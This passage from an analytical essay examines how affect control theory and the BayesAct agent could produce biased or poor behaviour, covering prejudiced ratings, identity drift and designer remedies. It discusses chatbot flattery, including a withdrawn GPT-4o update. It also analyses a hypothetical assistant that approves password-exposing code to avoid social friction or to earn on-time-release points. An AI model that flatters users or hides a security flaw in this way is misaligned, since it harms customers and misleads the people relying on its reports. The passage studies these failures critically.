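The equation for an actor's goodness shows how a prejudice in the ratings would affect an agent. Suppose a tutor, rated [1.5, 1.5, −0.2], insults a student, rated [1.5, 0.3, 0.8]. Hoey and colleagues rate "insult" at [−3.41, 1.67, 0.31]. Now suppose the tutor instead insults a student from a disliked group, and the dictionary rates such students 2 points lower on evaluation.

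| Person insulted | Tutor's goodness afterwards | Squared gap from 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| student with an evaluation of 1.5 | −2.3 | 14.8 |
| student with an evaluation of −0.5 | −1.0 | 6.2 |

The same insult to the disliked student takes the tutor less than half as far out of character. The prejudice therefore weakens the model's resistance to bullying, especially for the students most likely to be bullied elsewhere. On this one measure, though, encouraging either student still fits a tutor much better than insulting them.

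Prejudice can also affect an observer's guess about who someone is, before any sentiment is applied. In the example of the woman in a white coat, *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* notes that an observer with a gender stereotype will tend to guess that she is a nurse. If the observer thinks this 70 per cent likely, the woman's expected potency is 0.7 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 2.95, or about 2.2. If she is in fact a doctor, the observer will treat her as about 0.7 points less powerful than the dictionary rates doctors. Correcting the ratings of doctors would not help her, because the mistake is in the guess about who she is.

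Hoey has written about such problems himself. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2021) compares the theories of emotion that engineers build into AI. Stark and Hoey most strongly criticize systems said to read universal emotions from faces, and they present BayesAct as an instructive contrast. But they hold that any choice of model and data brings norms and values into a system, often without the designers noticing. They say affect control theory contains an implicit idea of morality, embedded in cultural norms.

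Stark and Hoey also warn that the theory predicts typical reactions, which some people will not have. Even if students generally like encouragement, a particular student may find it patronising. BayesAct can learn that it has misjudged someone's identity, but it still assumes that everyone with that identity feels the same way about being encouraged.

### The role decides what counts as good conduct

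An agent that keeps deflection low acts in line with its identity, so it will behave badly if its designer gives it a bad one. In Asghar and Hoey's figures, the ideal act toward a friend is [1.98, 1.09, 0.96] for an agent with the identity "friend" and [−0.26, −0.81, −0.77] for one with the identity "scrooge". Changing only the agent's identity lowers the kindness of its ideal act, the first number, by 2.2 points.

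The role the agent assigns to the *user* matters nearly as much. A friend's ideal act has an evaluation of 1.98 towards another friend but only 0.46 towards a scrooge. If the agent mistook a polite person for a scrooge, it would treat them more coolly, and they might then respond coolly enough to seem like one.

Even if a designer gives a BayesAct agent a suitable identity, the agent may not keep it. In one of Asghar and Hoey's games, an agent began 80 per cent inclined to see itself as a friend. In the first round, both it and its partner gave, and the partner sent a friendly signal, at [1.44, 1.11, 0.61]. But a friend would have expected something warmer, close to "flatter", at [2.1, 1.45, 0.82]. The agent took the difference as evidence about its own identity, and after that round the nearest word for that identity was "failure".

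Giving the agent a firmer identity would prevent this slide. It would also remove the flexibility that helped the robots coordinate.

### Acts that feel alike

Even a well-chosen role cannot separate acts that people feel the same way about. To illustrate what noise does to communication, Hoey and colleagues list very different behaviours whose profiles are close together:

| Behaviours | Distance between profiles |
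|---|---|
| cajole, seduce | 0.095 |
| sue, spank | 0.20 |
| command, tackle | 0.20 |
| medicate, caress | 0.50 |
| shout at, knock out | 0.50 |

A teacher may cajole a student into trying one more exercise, but seducing the student would end the teacher's career. Yet the ratings of the two acts differ by less than 0.1 points, well inside the error of a typical survey. In the earlier example of the professor and student, the professor's resulting goodness would differ by no more than 0.08 points between the two acts. The ratings are not necessarily wrong, because raters judged each verb without knowing who was doing it to whom, and seduction between adults of equal standing may seem no worse than cajoling.

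Hoey and colleagues' tutor could never have made this mistake, because it chose from a list of prewritten sentences. That protection depended on whoever wrote the list, which also included an insult about the student's intelligence. BayesAct would seldom choose the insult, because it would be the nearest sentence only if the target behaviour were extremely unkind. Deleting it would have been simpler and completely reliable. A short list of rules works better than a distance in EPA space for preventing conduct that is never acceptable.

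### Flattery and its opposite

"Flatter" is a harder case, because a designer can't ban every kind remark. Its profile is 0.3 points from that of "suggest", [1.8, 1.4, 0.8]. Both are about 0.4 points from a friend's ideal act towards another friend, while "criticize", [−2.65, 1.35, −0.13], is 4.8 points from it. A companion chatbot in the role of a friend would have a strong reason to avoid criticism and no reason to prefer a useful suggestion to flattery.

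Keeping deflection low limits some flattery, since an agent that sees a user as a novice should not call them a genius. But if the user behaves like a misunderstood genius and the agent infers that identity, agreeing with a grandiose plan would keep deflection low.

The opposite error, confirming a user's negative identity, may be worse. In the experiment with two raters, students with low self-esteem preferred the rater who had criticised them. An agent that learns identities from behaviour could conclude that a despondent user is a failure and treat them as one. The leaders of the support groups that Linda Francis observed instead built up identities that members did not yet feel they had. An agent that aims only to keep deflection low has no reason to start doing this.

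Recent experience with chatbots suggests that flattery has several causes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. The company said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. The AvataRena results from the same year could mean that affect control theory tones down a chatbot's automatic enthusiasm, though DeepMoji was an unreliable measure. Anthropic's 2026 study linked flattery to emotion patterns inside the model it examined.

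OpenAI's mistake is the most relevant to BayesAct because users' approval and low deflection both measure how an exchange feels, and both can look good while the advice gets worse. The two measures differ for users who think badly of themselves, who may like praise even though it conflicts with how they see themselves and so raises deflection. An experiment could have confident and unconfident users discuss the same flawed plan with an agent trained on approval or one that minimizes deflection, and count how often each agent points out the flaw.

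### One case, three different acts

Suppose an AI assistant works in a software team. Its designer has given it the identity of an employee and the team's leader the identity of its boss. The leader asks it to approve some new code. The assistant finds that the code exposes customers' passwords and that two colleagues have already copied it into a program due for release that evening.

The assistant can agree, suggest a correction to the leader in private, or criticise the code in front of the whole team. In the simulation described earlier, an employee's ideal act towards a boss was [1.84, 0.03, 0.74].

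| Act towards the leader | Distance from the ideal act | Whom it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| agree | small | nobody, but it causes the least deflection |
| suggest a correction in private | 1.4 | the leader, who can repair the code without embarrassment |
| criticise the code in front of the team | 4.8 | the team and its customers, because the colleagues can stop the release |

The private suggestion is as kind as the ideal act, and is further from it only because it is more forceful than an employee should be. The leader needs that extra force. But if the leader is slow to act or decides to keep the mistake quiet, the private suggestion does not help anyone else.

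A task reward could change the assistant's choice. An employee who corrects a boss causes a deflection of only about 2.0, so even a modest reward for secure code would make the assistant speak up. A larger reward could justify the public criticism. The assistant would then do the right thing because its designer had thought about security, and the sentiments would mostly affect its wording.

Such a reward can do harm if the designer chooses it badly. If the assistant earned points for every release that went out on time, agreeing would earn it the points and also produce the lowest deflection. Keeping deflection low restrains an agent with a bad goal only when pursuing that goal would also violate social expectations.

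### What a designer can do about it

One remedy is to choose an identity for the agent, such as "adviser" or "inspector", for which giving unwelcome news fits the role. But people rate some such roles, like auditor, as slightly bad, so an agent with that identity might confirm that rating by being unpleasant as well as honest. Researchers have barely tested the choice of identity. The exam tutor was always a "tutor" and the handwashing program an "assistant", so neither shows whether users would have done better with another identity.

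Another approach is to learn the sentiments from the group the agent will join. Researchers have tried this with a gay church and one other church, with GitHub users, and with people who had played the prisoner's dilemma. Using the group's own ratings improved the predictions for the gay church but made the agents in the prisoner's dilemma less like people.

Surveys are slow, and the University of Waterloo lists work by Areej Alhothali and Hoey on extending the dictionaries automatically from text. Using a language model would be quicker still, but Tak warns that most models' focus on the actor could reinforce narrow interpretations of people in schools, hospitals and hiring. A tutor built on such a model might judge a student more by a label than by what the student does.

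Using local sentiments also doesn't correct local prejudice. An agent that had learned from the Unitarian congregation would have expected unhappy encounters between its members and gay people. A designer could overrule the survey, for example by giving all students the same profile regardless of group. This seems worth doing, even though it requires the designer to make the kind of moral decision the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

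A designer could also make the planner reject any act above a fixed deflection, however high its reward, instead of subtracting deflection from the reward. With a limit of 5, an employee could still correct a boss, but a nurse could not abandon a patient, because that causes a deflection of 19.0. The limit would not stop a villain from being cruel or a friend from flattering, because those acts are in character. The closest method tried so far is Asghar and Hoey's narrow sampling, which kept manipulation fairly rare when the robots had two seconds to plan.

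The most cautious approach is to use the model to warn people and leave the decision to them. VIPCare works roughly this way, but it is still untested in everyday care. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* proposes software that would advise online teams on whom to admit or promote. Such advice is much riskier because the people it concerns may never learn why a team passed them over.

Warnings would miss low-deflection harms such as flattery, and would sometimes go off when an employee was right to contradict a boss. They could also change the people who receive them, since, as Stark and Hoey point out, people often adjust their attitudes to fit a supposedly objective measure of emotion. A care worker whose phone flagged every unusual remark might learn to speak in ways that avoid the flags. Stark and Hoey want oversight authorities to give extra scrutiny to any system that models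 emotion, whatever its purpose, and they ask whether some of these systems should exist at all.

How much the program reports also matters. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* gives the example of a doctor who harasses a patient. The model calculates a profile of [−4.3, 1.4, 1.7] for the kind of person who would do this, and the nearest word in the dictionary is "rapist". A program that alerted a supervisor to the harassment would be useful, but it should not report the label, because the label comes from three numbers and nobody has accused the doctor of rape.
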